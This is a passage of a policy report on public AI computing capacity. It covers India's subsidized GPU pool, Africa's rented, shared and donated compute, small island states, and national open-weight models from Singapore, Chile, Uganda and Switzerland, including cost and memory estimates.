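The best argument for the pool is that it makes computing more affordable for small research groups. A project that needs 5,000 hours on H100s costs about $5,400 in India and $11,500 to $15,000 at the foreign price MeitY cites. That difference can determine whether a university department goes ahead with the project. Subbarao says the rupee price has given researchers a viable alternative to clouds that charge in dollars. The pool also suits public agencies that must keep their data in India.

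But the rules exclude some of the people with the least access. A young researcher with few citations or a startup with no revenue or investors may not qualify. The Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy center, argues that subsidies replace a financial barrier with an administrative one. It proposes giving users vouchers to spend on any cloud that meets open standards, and requiring them to publish their models and data in return. Vouchers would be faster and let users choose chips that suit them. They would also send some public money to Amazon and Microsoft, so a government that wants local suppliers would have to restrict which clouds qualify.

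Officials must also decide whether to spread the chips widely or concentrate them. Hari Balaji of the consulting firm EY told Singh that India should back a few strong players, because scale matters so much in advanced models. Subbarao would first give easy basic access to researchers working on Indian languages and safety, then give startups more access as they show results. The subsidy figures suggest that India already concentrates its money, as Balaji advises, though its many small projects look more like Subbarao's approach.

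Sahdev (2026) argues in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* that the mission spends too much on chips. Computing takes more than 40 percent of the budget, yet it gets cheaper every year without public help, and a GPU is outdated within a few years. He would put more money into data in India's many languages, which no foreign company will collect for the country. Subbarao agrees that even 50,000 H100s would not make up for a shortage of text in Indian languages.

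The argument about aging chips is much stronger against the new round, which commits the state to the same machines until about 2031, than against the original design, in which private companies own the chips and bear the loss when they age. The point about data seems right in either case. Most of the chips are unused, so the next rupee would probably do more good spent on speech recordings and digitized text than on another GPU.

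The pool's size is a problem only if India wants to compete with the leading laboratories. Raghav Chadha, an opposition member of parliament, complained in February 2026 that the pool was too small to train advanced models (Free Press Journal's *'GPU Shortage Could Choke Data Centre Expansion'* (2026)). That is true of the most advanced models, but the pool is large enough for Sarvam's models and for thousands of smaller projects that adapt existing ones. Tripling the pool would not keep India at the frontier for long, and India does not yet use all the capacity it has.

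### Electricity and water

*The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026) models a cluster of 1,024 H100s in several countries. In India, the cluster would use 22.9 million liters of water a year with evaporative cooling, and its electricity would produce 13,795 tons of carbon dioxide because India burns so much coal. The same computing in Sweden would produce 412 tons.

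For 38,000 chips running all year, these figures come to about 87 megawatts, 850 million liters of water and 510,000 tons of carbon dioxide. This is an upper estimate, since many of the pool's chips use less power than an H100 and most are idle. The power would be less than 0.04 percent of India's record peak demand. The water would be about 0.6 percent of the 150 billion liters that Syed and colleagues estimate Indian data centers used in 2024.

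The pool is therefore a minor burden nationally, but data centers draw their water locally, and the same study classes 43 percent of India's sub-regions as under extremely high water stress. Immersion cooling, which submerges the machines in liquid, would avoid nearly all of this water use. The government could make it a condition of joining the pool, or at least publish each supplier's water use. These measures would matter even more for the three American companies' projects, which will need far more power and water than the pool.

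### What India's market is worth in a negotiation

Few countries can offer a supplier 100 million users of one AI service. India has also shown that it will shut foreign companies out of its market. In June 2020, after a deadly border clash with China, it banned TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps, although TikTok had around 200 million Indian users. A similar ban on American services would be much harder, because India's software industry earns most of its export income in the United States.

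India's large number of users also brings in relatively little money. ORF points out that revenue per user and business spending are higher in North America and Europe. OpenAI would like to keep its Indian users, but it could lose many of them without losing much income.

There is little sign that market size has influenced Washington. ORF names Indonesia and Brazil among ChatGPT's fastest-growing markets, but BIS put both on its diversion list in November. India gained access to Anthropic's Project Glasswing in late May 2026, but the June order did not exempt it. Washington seems to care more about where chips might end up than about how many people use American software, so India's best protection is probably a clean record on diversion.

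Companies are easier to influence because they want Indian customers enough to spend tens of billions of dollars on data centers there, and they need land, power connections and permits from Indian authorities. At 2 kilowatts a chip, Google's site at Visakhapatnam could power about 500,000 GPUs if it held nothing else. If India reserved 8 percent of that for domestic users, the share Brazil's Redata required in its poorer regions, it would get about 40,000 chips, more than its whole public pool. India would also have to set a price for these chips, which Redata did not do. Google could object and build less, but a smaller country that made the same demand would be much more likely to lose the project altogether.

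## African countries: rented, shared and donated computing power

Few African governments can subsidize chips that local companies have already installed, as India's can. In the 2025 Oxford census, South Africa was the only African country where the big cloud companies offered AI chips. Users elsewhere on the continent rent machines abroad, wait for someone to build locally, or rely on donors.

### Chips, cloud use and electricity

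Africa has 18 percent of the world's people and, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *African infrastructure boom fails to close global ‘compute’ gap*, roughly 0.2 percent of its AI compute and 0.3 percent of its public cloud use. Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026) puts the continent's share of data center capacity at 0.6 percent. Counts of data centers vary with the definition. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026) counts more than 140 large ones in operation, mostly in Nigeria, South Africa, Egypt and Kenya, while *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026) cites about 260.

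*Only five percent of Africa’s AI talent has the compute power* (Tsado and Lee, 2024) puts the "penetration" of cloud computing at 15 percent in Africa and 71 percent in Europe. These figures are often attributed to the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), but the article is a guest post on its website. Tsado and Lee give no source and don't say whether they mean companies or people, so the figures are only a rough sign of the gap.

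Lee, who runs Zindi, a network of African data scientists, and a coauthor analyzed what computing power 11,000 of its members used. About 1 percent had GPUs in their own offices and 4 percent paid for GPUs in the cloud. The other 95 percent used ordinary laptops or Google Colab, a free service with tight limits.

Almost 600 million Africans have no electricity, according to *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026). Ethiopia's power plants have a combined capacity of about 9,500 megawatts, less than the 10,000 that OpenAI plans for its Stargate data centers. Only a quarter of Nigeria's installed capacity works. But a research cluster needs far less power than a hyperscale campus. Syed and colleagues estimate that 1,024 H100s need at most 2.35 megawatts, including cooling, or 0.02 percent of Ethiopia's capacity. For a cluster of that size, the difficulty is keeping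 the power on, and diesel backup is expensive.

### Renting from abroad

A startup in Lagos can rent the same chips as one in London, but it may be unable to pay for them. Cloud companies usually require an international bank card, and only about 4 percent of people in sub-Saharan Africa had a credit card in 2021 (Manouan, Anagbah et al., 2026, *Take the Train*). Many Africans use mobile money, which the large cloud platforms barely accept. Prices are in dollars, so they rise in naira whenever Nigeria's currency is devalued. According to GSMA's *Bridging the new digital divide*, Ethiopia's currency controls restrict payments for cloud services, and its import taxes raise the price of hardware.

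For most users in Africa, a nearby seller who accepts local currency seems to matter more than a nearby data center. A request from Africa to an Amazon or Microsoft cloud region and back takes a median of 74 to 84 milliseconds, compared with 12 to 15 in Europe and North America. Someone waiting several seconds for a chatbot's answer will not notice the extra delay, though it can spoil a live spoken conversation.

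Manouan and colleagues also list US chip controls as a barrier, but BIS has since abolished the tiers they describe. Most African buyers now need no license. The exceptions include Egypt, which is in the country group for missile concerns, and countries under a US arms embargo, such as Sudan.

### Cassava's cluster in Cape Town

Cassava Technologies, a telecoms and data center group founded by the Zimbabwean billionaire Strive Masiyiwa, is the main African company trying to sell AI computing across the continent. In March 2025 it signed a deal with Nvidia to put GPUs in South Africa, Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. The first cluster was due by that June, according to Nanyang Technological University's *Nvidia and Zimbabwean billionaire to boost African AI capacity* (2025). TechCentral reported that the company planned 3,000 chips in South Africa and 12,000 in all within three to four years.

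In November 2025 Masiyiwa told a conference that the 12,000 chips were "already here" in Cape Town and that Cassava was signing up customers, according to ITWeb (2025). But Brainstorm, a South African technology magazine, put the Cape Town share at about 3,000, and in March 2026 Cassava Technologies' *Cassava scales African AI Infrastructure with NVIDIA-Powered AI Factories* still described expansion to the other four countries as planned. Masiyiwa also said that Nvidia had told him there were only 80 of its GPUs in Africa, which cannot be literally true because Amazon had offered older Nvidia chips in Cape Town since 2020.

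The best evidence of how many chips are installed comes from TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, which placed the Cape Town cluster 36th in June 2026. The cluster's listed core count matches 248 servers with eight Nvidia H200s each, or 1,984 chips. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 and more memory. The 1,984 chips are about two-thirds of the number planned for South Africa and a sixth of the number planned for the continent, though Cassava may have more that it left out of the test.

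That is still a large cluster for research. Running nonstop, it could supply about 17 million GPU-hours a year, enough to repeat the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 six times. In August 2026 four companies announced what they called Africa's most powerful AI cloud, with just over 400 GPUs in South Africa, according to Tech.Africa's *400 NVIDIA GPUs to power a South African AI cloud* (2026). Even if all of them were GB300s, they would have less TPP than Cassava's cluster.

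Cassava's announcements give no hourly price, but TechCentral reported a cost of $45,000 to $60,000 per chip. Over five years of constant use, that is roughly $1.00 to $1.40 an hour before electricity, staff and interest. If the chips are idle half the time, the cost per hour of use doubles. India's lowest bid for an H100 was $1.80 an hour, so Cassava could compete on price only by keeping its machines busy. That probably explains why it plans to sell spare capacity to Nvidia's cloud customers worldwide. If those customers include Chinese companies, the US limit of 12 million TPP would cap their share at a little over a third of the cluster.

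Cassava's known customers and partners include South Africa's national research computing center and Zindi. The Rockefeller Foundation (2025), an American charity, arranged computing time for organizations it funds in eight countries, including Ethiopia and Sierra Leone. Cassava also resells access to Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, according to the South African journalist Kathy Gibson. The US government could suspend access to Gemini and Claude, but not to an open-weight model running on the Cape Town chips.

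The cluster is also small for a continent. An executive quoted in TechCabal's *Africa can’t build 54 clouds, and importing one won’t fix it* (2026) called a couple of thousand GPUs "a drop in the ocean". Private companies currently lead most of the building, and another speaker at the same event wanted governments to invest some of their own money so that projects have an institutional investor inside the country.

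### The Microsoft and G42 data center in Kenya

Kenya sought computing power from a major cloud provider. In May 2024, during President William Ruto's state visit to Washington, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced an initial $1 billion investment in the country. G42 and its partners would build a geothermal-powered data center at Olkaria, in the Rift Valley. It would run Microsoft's Azure cloud and open within 24 months of the final agreements. The companies also promised a Swahili and English AI model, a startup lab and better internet connections.

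The document was a letter of intent, and G42's role was to "lead the arrangement" of the $1 billion, which is weaker than a promise to pay it. Kenya's part was more specific. It would adopt a "cloud-first" policy that encouraged agencies and state-owned companies to move their data and software to the cloud, and it would use the new data center for public services. Until the center was ready, Kenya would work toward using cloud services from the UAE, which could have meant moving government data abroad.

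By September 2025 the developers had not started construction. Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026) describes the project as unlikely to go ahead and reports that Ruto blamed a shortage of electricity. He said the project would need a third of Kenya's 3,000 megawatts, and that switching it on would mean cutting power to half the country.

Ruto's figure fits only the campus's final stage. According to *A $1 billion Microsoft data center is stalling* (Tolomia, 2026), the campus would have started at about 100 megawatts, roughly 3 percent of national capacity, and grown to 1 gigawatt. Ruto was using the example to argue for $38 billion of energy and other infrastructure, so he had a reason to stress the shortage.

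Money better explains the delay to Microsoft and G42's data center in Kenya. Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s African Data Center Falters on Payment Demands* (2026) reports that the companies asked Kenya's government to commit to paying for a set amount of capacity each year. The government could not offer as much as they wanted, and the talks broke down. Officials told Semafor that the Treasury had also not approved the funding. John Tanui, the senior civil servant in the technology ministry, says the project is still alive and needs "some structuring".

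Microsoft and Kenya both had sound reasons. Tsado and Miller (2025) warn in *Africa's AI moment* that new African data centers risk sitting empty without reliable customers, and a guarantee would have moved that risk from Microsoft to Kenyan taxpayers. India has accepted such a risk for 10,000 GPUs, but it can redistribute the computing time to hundreds of projects, while Kenya would have been buying capacity on Microsoft's platform for agencies that mostly had not yet moved to the cloud. Kenya's refusal was probably sensible, though it left the country without the data center.

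Smaller projects have continued. A 60-megawatt data center with the local developer EcoCloud is under discussion. Airtel is building a 44-megawatt one near Nairobi, and Telecompaper's *Oracle discusses Nairobi Region progress with Kenyan government* describes an Oracle cloud region that was moving closer to launch in November 2026. Oracle will rent space from a local company, iXAfrica, instead of building a new campus.

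Other parts of the 2024 package have weakened too. The startup lab was supposed to get its mentors from Microsoft's development center in Nairobi, which had 500 employees. Microsoft told staff in October 2026 that it was ending engineering there, according to *Microsoft’s Nairobi Africa Development Centre Reportedly Closing Its Engineering Operations* (Whitehead, 2026).

### Chinese-built government data centers

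Several African governments already had data centers built by Chinese companies. Senegal opened one in June 2021 at Diamniadio, a new town near Dakar. Huawei built and equipped it, and a Chinese loan covered most of the roughly €70 million cost. President Macky Sall ordered the government to move its data there from servers abroad. Kenya signed a similar deal with Huawei in 2019 for a data center at Konza, a planned technology city.

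A state company runs Senegal's data center, so the government decides who uses it, and the machines would keep running for some time if Huawei left. The government still needs Huawei for parts and software updates, and it must repay the loan even if it barely uses the data center. Microsoft's proposal would have put a similar burden on Kenya's Treasury, but Kenya would have received a service contract instead of its own data center.

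The loan terms are hard to check. In 2021 Anna Gelpern and colleagues examined 100 Chinese loan contracts with 24 governments and found confidentiality clauses in every one signed since 2014. A parliament may therefore be unable to learn what its government promised or what happens if it misses a payment.

Organizations that own their equipment may also not know everything it does. In 2018 the French newspaper Le Monde reported that servers in the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa had copied data to Shanghai every night for five years. China had paid for and built the headquarters. Both China and the African Union denied the report.

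These data centers provide little computing power for AI, since they mainly store records and run ordinary government software. A government could put GPU servers in a data center's spare space, and a few would be enough to run a good open-weight model for its ministries. The GPUs would most likely come from Nvidia, because Huawei has few AI chips to export.

### Donated hours and UNDP's shared nodes

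UNDP's timbuktoo program supports African startups and university innovation centers. It is also setting up small shared clusters called AI Compute Nodes, though Syed and colleagues describe the nodes as already launched. In *Africa's AI Moment* (2025), UNDP expects the nodes to run on renewable energy where possible and to save up to $600,000 a year in operating costs, but does not give the number of chips. UNDP's *Ethiopia Launches an AI UniPod* (2026) reports that the Ethiopian Artificial Intelligence Institute opened a related site in February 2026, a research lab in Addis Ababa with computing equipment from UNDP.

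Donors have published clearer figures for computing time abroad. The AI Hub for Sustainable Development, which Italy and UNDP run, announced 1.5 million GPU-hours for 130 African innovators in February 2026, according to UNDP's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact* (2026). Most of the partners are foreign, including Cineca, the Italian consortium that runs the Leonardo supercomputer in Bologna, and Amazon and Microsoft, which gave credits. The average share is about 11,500 hours, enough to run eight GPUs for two months, which can be sufficient to adapt a model to a new language. The whole donation equals about one month of computing on Cassava's cluster.

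The help is also temporary. The Hub's first program ran for six months, from October 2025 to March 2026, according to UN Innovation Network's *AI Hub Compute Accelerator Programme Application* (2025). A startup that trains a model on donated hours still has to pay to run it afterwards. Tsado and Lee add that African researchers with cloud credits often wait until American users are asleep to get newer GPUs, and that using credits doesn't teach anyone to install or maintain a cluster.

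They prefer donating machines to donating cloud credits. They estimate that $1 million of credits would support 10 startups for two years, while the same money spent on local GPUs would support 15 startups for five years, with twice the daily use for each. That is 7.5 times as much computing. But their cloud price works out to $33 an hour, about what Amazon then charged for a server with eight A100s. At India's lowest bid, such a server would cost $13 an hour, which cuts the advantage to about three times. The advantage would shrink further if the donated machines broke down or sat idle, or if the estimate for local GPUs leaves out staff costs. Donating machines still looks better for a donor that can commit for five years and find a competent host, and credits are better for a single project.

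### The proposed UN fund and the money so far

In September 2024 the High-level Advisory Body on AI, an expert group appointed by UN Secretary-General António Guterres, proposed a global fund and a capacity development network as a more permanent arrangement. The fund would collect money and in-kind donations, such as computing time, and pass them to countries that cannot buy their own computing power. The network would link training centers in different regions, find people able to use the fund's resources, and give the centers' researchers and officials computing time, data and expert help.

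Governments adopted the cheaper parts of the report. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The dialogue, whose first meeting was scheduled for Geneva in July 2026, is a forum for discussion and cannot raise money. At the February 2026 summit in India, Guterres asked for $3 billion for the fund, but the summit's declaration was voluntary and did not commit anyone to an amount. In a July 2026 report, Cai and Guan still recommended that governments create a "multilateral financing window".

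Three billion dollars is less than Anthropic pays xAI in three months. At Cassava's prices, $3 billion would buy 50,000 to 67,000 chips, or 25 to 34 times the confirmed number in Cape Town. African governments have endorsed much larger sums, but most of that money has no known source.

| Plan | Announced | Known progress |
|---|---|---|
| Cassava | 12,000 chips in five countries | About 2,000 chips in Cape Town |
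| Microsoft and G42 in Kenya | $1 billion to start | No construction reported; talks stalled |
| AI Hub | 1.5 million GPU-hours | Hours allotted to 130 innovators |
| Africa AI Fund | $60 billion | 49 countries endorsed it |
| AI 10 Billion Initiative | Up to $10 billion by 2035 | UNDP and the African Development Bank began designing it in February 2026 |
| UN global fund | $3 billion | Guterres has asked for it |

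Only Cassava and the AI Hub have provided computing power that people can use, and their plans are among the smallest in the table. The UN's economic commission for Africa suggests that governments borrow, collect more tax and draw on pension funds, according to Shore Africa's *UN urges Africa to borrow, boost revenue to fund AI infrastructure gap* (2026). Pension funds need a steady return, which an AI cluster with few paying customers cannot guarantee, so power plants and fiber cables would be safer investments.

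### Whether a pool can bargain

Schoemaker sees shared African standards and institutions, such as the African Union's AI strategy and the continental free-trade area, as a source of collective bargaining power. Vaccines are a useful test of this idea, because pooled buying worked for routine products with competing makers but failed when richer buyers wanted the same scarce supply. Since the late 1970s, Latin American and Caribbean countries have bought vaccines together through a fund at the Pan American Health Organization, and even tiny islands pay the same low price as Brazil. In 2021 COVAX, the global pool for COVID-19 vaccines, delivered only about half of the 2 billion doses it had planned, because rich countries had ordered first and India stopped exports.

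AI chips are closer to the COVID-19 case. Nvidia gives priority to companies that spend tens of billions of dollars a year, and Africa accounts for 0.3 percent of public cloud use. Access to models is closer to routine vaccines, because several companies sell similar products and open-weight models limit what they can charge. A group of governments could reasonably ask those companies for prices in local currency, payment by mobile money and the right to move data elsewhere. Cai and Guan recommend similar "non-lock-in" clauses and expect loose cooperation on particular issues, such as the price of computing, more than a united bloc.

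A shared cluster is useful even without better prices, because it spreads the fixed costs and keeps the machines busier. The hard part is deciding who gets to use it. Speakers at a Duke University event, described in *Compute as Power* (Connerly, 2026), wanted rules on membership, contributions, allocation and disputes before anyone builds a pool, since otherwise the biggest contributors could dictate the terms. Half of the time on LUMI, a shared European supercomputer in Finland, goes to researchers from across Europe through open calls, and the other half goes to the countries that helped pay for it, in proportion to their contributions. An African cluster could reserve a larger open share, but South Africa, Nigeria or Egypt would then have less reason to pay.

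Location would also matter more than in Europe. A Ghanaian ministry that uses a pooled cluster in Cape Town depends on South African courts, electricity and politics as well as on American chips. Schoemaker warns that hosting a server is different from governing what runs on it or being able to move it. For example, under the Kenyan plan, foreign data stored in a "trusted data zone" in Kenya would have stayed under the laws of the country it came from, but Kenya could still have inspected the site or cut its electricity.

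### Very small states

A national cluster makes no sense for the smallest countries. Tuvalu, in the Pacific, has about 10,000 people. The 1,024-chip cluster that Syed and colleagues modeled would probably use more electricity than the whole country, and Tuvalu wouldn't have enough work for it. Suppose a larger island state has 1,000 officials who each ask a model 20 questions a day and get 500-word answers, for a total of 10 million words. One server with eight H100s can generate roughly 2,000 words a second with a mid-sized open-weight model, so it would finish the day's work in under an hour and a half.

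Cai and Guan place Pacific and Caribbean states in a group that mostly works through regional and international institutions and borrows their rules. That seems right for computing too. A regional body such as the Caribbean Community could negotiate one contract to rent capacity for all its members, and employ the few engineers that no member could afford alone. Small states have little to offer a supplier, but each has a full vote in the UN General Assembly, so they have more say over a UN fund than over any commercial contract.

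Countries can also keep legal control of data stored abroad. Since 2018 Estonia has kept copies of its government records in Luxembourg, in server rooms with legal protection like an embassy's. The Kenyan trusted data zone would have offered foreign governments something similar. An island state that may lose its data center to a cyclone has good reason to want this, as long as the host keeps its promise during a dispute.

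Renting computing power from a foreign cloud depends on an international cable connection. In January 2022 a volcanic eruption cut Tonga's only international submarine cable, and the repair took five weeks. A foreign cloud contract would not have helped during that time. A small open-weight model on a computer in the capital, with local copies of the records that hospitals and emergency services need most, would have kept working as long as the island had power.

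## Open-weight models: national projects in Singapore, Chile and Switzerland

Public or nonprofit teams in Singapore, Chile, Switzerland and Uganda have each published an open-weight model for their own country or region. The Swiss team trained its model from scratch, and the other three adapted a foreign company's model.

### What a download includes

With the weights and the published code, a government can run the model on its own machines, test it as often as it likes, adapt it and keep the same version for years. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for governments co-written by developers of the Singaporean and Swiss models, says that commercial providers often retire a version within months to about a year. A hospital that has tested a downloaded model on its own cases can rely on the results until it changes models.

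Open-weight models rarely come with their training data. Without it, a ministry cannot rebuild the model from scratch, check whether it learned from the private records of the country's citizens, or tell whether it scored well on a test only because it had already seen the questions. The developer has no obligation to release a next version, and its license may restrict how people use the current one.

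Teams adapt a model in several ways, at very different costs. Continued pretraining trains the model on billions more tokens (words or pieces of words) and changes all its weights. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them. Many of the weight tables in Meta's Llama 3.1 70B have 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or 67 million numbers. LoRA can adjust such a table with two tables of 8,192 by 16, which together have 262,144 numbers, or 0.4 percent as many.

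Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* suggests giving one shared Latin American model separate LoRA add-ons for uses such as Argentine tax filings and Chile's public health system. An add-on works only with the model it was trained on, so a team should keep the training data in case it changes models and has to retrain the add-on.

### Memory for one copy and for many users

The memory a model needs depends on its number of parameters and the bits that store each one:

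memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each needs 140 GB of memory. The page for Chile's model on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, lists the same figure for the weights alone. Two Nvidia H100 chips, with 80 GB each, have barely enough memory to hold them. Rounding each parameter to 4 bits cuts the requirement to 35 GB, usually with some loss of accuracy, and the model then fits on one H100 or two good gaming cards.

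A model with a trillion parameters needs about 1,000 GB of memory at 8 bits per parameter. That takes up most of the memory in a server with eight H200s, which have 141 GB each, and is more than a server with eight H100s can hold. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is this large but uses only 32 billion parameters for each token. This saves a lot of computation but little memory, because the server must keep all the parameters in memory.

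Each conversation takes extra memory because the model stores intermediate results for every token it has read. For Llama 3.1 70B at 16 bits, this is about 0.33 MB per token, or 2.6 GB for an 8,000-token conversation. A server with eight H100s has 500 GB left after loading the weights, enough for about 190 such conversations at once.

One such server is more than enough for an island state's 1,000 officials. But if a million citizens each asked five questions in an eight-hour day, and each answer took 30 seconds, an average of about 5,200 answers would be in progress at any moment. The service would need 28 servers just to have enough memory, and 44 to keep up if each server writes 2,000 words a second and each answer is 500 words long. Renting the 44 servers at India's lowest bid for an H100 would cost about $5.5 million a year.

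### Singapore's changes of base model

AI Singapore, a national research program, makes SEA-LION, short for Southeast Asian Languages in One Network. In late 2022, Singapore decided to build it, mainly to learn how to train large models and secondarily out of concern about sending sensitive data to foreign APIs. The first version, from late 2023, came in two sizes, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. AI Singapore trained it from scratch, partly because the license for Meta's first Llama model did not allow commercial use.

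Licenses for open models soon became more generous, and the leading models grew too large for a team using only legally obtained data to match. The second and third versions of SEA-LION were therefore built on other companies' open models. *OpenSeal* (2026), a paper on a rival Southeast Asian model, lists Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma as bases for SEA-LION v3.5, and Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen for v4. The third version reached 70 billion parameters, but users in the region found smaller models more practical and cheaper to run, so the main v4 model had 27 billion.

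The base model changed again in September 2026. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), AI Singapore's technical report, describes two models adapted from Nvidia's Nemotron 3, with 30 billion and 120 billion parameters. Continued pretraining on 32 H200s took 114 hours for the smaller model and 187 hours for the larger. With later fine-tuning, the total was about 13,200 chip-hours, which would cost about $40,000 at $3 an hour. The full cost was certainly higher. Lu and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the computing of its final run, and the SEA-LION report lists 41 contributors, whose salaries probably cost far more than the chips.

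AI Singapore measures the results with SEA-HELM, a set of tests in seven Southeast Asian languages that it writes with native speakers. The larger model scored 63.4, against 49.3 for Nvidia's original. Its Burmese score rose from 5.0 to 31.4 and its Tamil score from 21.8 to 56.4. The smaller model gained about 5 points. Since AI Singapore made both the model and the test, outside checks would be useful, but gains this large in Burmese and Tamil are unlikely to be a quirk of the test. Some scores fell, including the larger model's score for recognizing unsafe requests in Indonesian, which dropped from 55.2 to 49.3.

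AI Singapore also kept the tokenizer from Nvidia's Nemotron, which splits text into tokens, for SEA-LION. For Khmer, Lao and Tamil, this tokenizer produces about five times as many tokens as the previous SEA-LION tokenizer. A conversation in Tamil therefore takes up to five times as much memory, and answers take longer.

Nvidia supplied the base model, the chips, much of the training software and the larger model that guided SEA-LION's fine-tuning. Stanford HAI warns that a government that builds on every layer of Nvidia's technology would have to rewrite much of its code to move to a rival chipmaker. AI Singapore can change model suppliers more easily. In about three years it has moved its data and tests from Llama to Gemma, Qwen and Nemotron, which is good evidence that a national project does not have to keep its first base model.

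### Latam-GPT and its test scores

Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence, CENIA, leads Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America and the Caribbean. The motive, according to Tech Policy Press' *LatamGPT Navigates the Gap Between Regional Aspiration and Market Realities*, is that Spanish and Portuguese make up only 2 to 3 percent of the training material in existing models. More than 75 institutions helped gather data from 20 countries. President Gabriel Boric launched the model in February 2026, and CENIA published the weights on June 1. The model supports Spanish, Portuguese and English, and bne IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty* reports plans to add Indigenous languages.

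CENIA trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, released in 2024, on about 297 billion more tokens. Particle.news' *Chile Launches Latam-GPT, Open-Source AI Model Built for Latin America* reports that the first version was trained on Amazon's cloud with about $550,000. At $2.30 to $3 an hour per chip, that would buy 180,000 to 240,000 chip-hours. More training is planned on a supercomputer at the University of Tarapacá in northern Chile, which would reduce the project's reliance on Amazon.

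CENIA published no test scores with the weights, so the researcher Vladimir Araujo ran his own tests in Spanish. In *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn’t)* (2026), he compared Latam-GPT with Meta's own chat version of Llama 3.1 70B and two newer models less than half its size, Google's Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B.

| Test (percent correct) | Latam-GPT 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
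|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHOCLO: Latin American culture, 104,847 questions | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 | 27.1 |
| Trueque: Latin American culture, 500 questions | 54.2 | 51.6 | 67.0 | 46.0 |
| MMLU-ProX: academic reasoning | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
| MGSM: school mathematics | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 86.8 |

Latam-GPT answered about 2,000 more questions correctly than Llama on CHOCLO, a test CENIA itself wrote, but scored almost 16 points lower on academic reasoning. Araujo suspects catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities as it learns new material. This is plausible, but he cannot confirm it without the model's weights from after continued pretraining and before fine-tuning. He also ran almost every test only once, and another AI model graded the cultural answers.

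For a clinic or a tax office, the loss in reasoning probably matters more than a two-point gain in regional knowledge. In a second essay, *Local Knowledge at a Price*, Araujo argues that an adapted model inherits the limits of its base, so newer models soon overtake it. He would put more effort into the regional data, which developers could use with any model, for example by having the model look up facts as it answers. Singapore's data and tests have outlasted several base models, which supports his argument. But someone still has to apply the data, and CENIA's staff now know how to do that.

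### Sunflower, for Uganda's languages

Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organization, chose a narrower goal. *Sunflower* (Akera, Ouma and colleagues, 2025) describes two models, with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, adapted from Alibaba's Qwen 3 to Uganda's roughly 40 languages. Little text in these languages is online, so the team scanned out-of-print books, transcribed radio programs and lined up Bible translations verse by verse in 28 languages.

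In 24 of 31 Ugandan languages, the larger model translated more accurately than every alternative the developers tested. When they asked in Acholi how to apply for a passport, the smaller model gave usable instructions, while ChatGPT misread the question as one about distance. The developers ran these tests themselves, and accurate translation does not prove that a model reasons well.

The models can run on consumer hardware. Stored at 4 bits, the 32-billion-parameter version needs about 16 GB for its weights and fits on a single good gaming card. The smaller version needs 7 GB and can run on an ordinary laptop, though slowly. A district office could use either during an internet outage.

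### Apertus, trained from scratch

Switzerland trained its model, Apertus, from scratch. Researchers at its two federal technical universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released it in September 2025. The project began because Switzerland already had Alps, a public supercomputer with about 11,000 Nvidia chips. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report, credits CSCS with granting time on Alps.

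The largest version has 70 billion parameters. Training it on some 15 trillion tokens took about 6 million chip-hours on 4,096 chips, or around two months if all the chips ran continuously. Renting that many chip-hours at $2.30 to $3 each would cost $14 million to $18 million.

The table compares this with the adapted models. The SEA-LION v4.8 figures include fine-tuning.

| Model | Starting point | Chip-hours |
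|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION v4.8, 30 billion parameters | Nvidia's Nemotron 3 | 4,500 |
| SEA-LION v4.8, 120 billion parameters | Nvidia's Nemotron 3 | 8,700 |
| SEA-LION v3, 70 billion parameters | Meta's Llama | 76,000 |
| Latam-GPT, 70 billion parameters | Meta's Llama 3.1 | 180,000–240,000 (estimated from its budget) |
| Apertus, 70 billion parameters | None | 6 million |

Outsiders can examine the data used to train Switzerland's model, Apertus. The team used only public web data in fixed, versioned collections and filtered it to respect the rights of data owners. Agreeing on the filtering rules and applying them both took a long time. According to Lu and colleagues, the team wanted Apertus to stay close to the best open models on standard tests, and it led in many individual languages. By late 2026, newer models had overtaken it in general ability, just as Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 had overtaken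 Llama 3.1.

Training at this scale also needs rare skills. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026), an account by the engineers who supported Apertus, describes help from Nvidia and the computer maker HPE as instrumental. Switzerland probably still needs Nvidia's chips and engineers to train a new model, though it doesn't need permission from Meta or Alibaba.

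Lu and colleagues advise governments with little money or expertise to adapt an existing open model. That seems right for almost every country without a large public supercomputer. Apertus is still useful to these countries because they can inspect its data and reuse its methods.

### How far open models trail closed ones

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average since 2023. The lag varies with the task. In Anthropic's tests in June 2026, the open model Kimi K2.7 found the same software flaws as Fable 5. However, the German Marshall Fund did not expect Chinese models to match Mythos 5 soon. Comparisons of released models also leave out the stronger ones that American companies keep for internal use.

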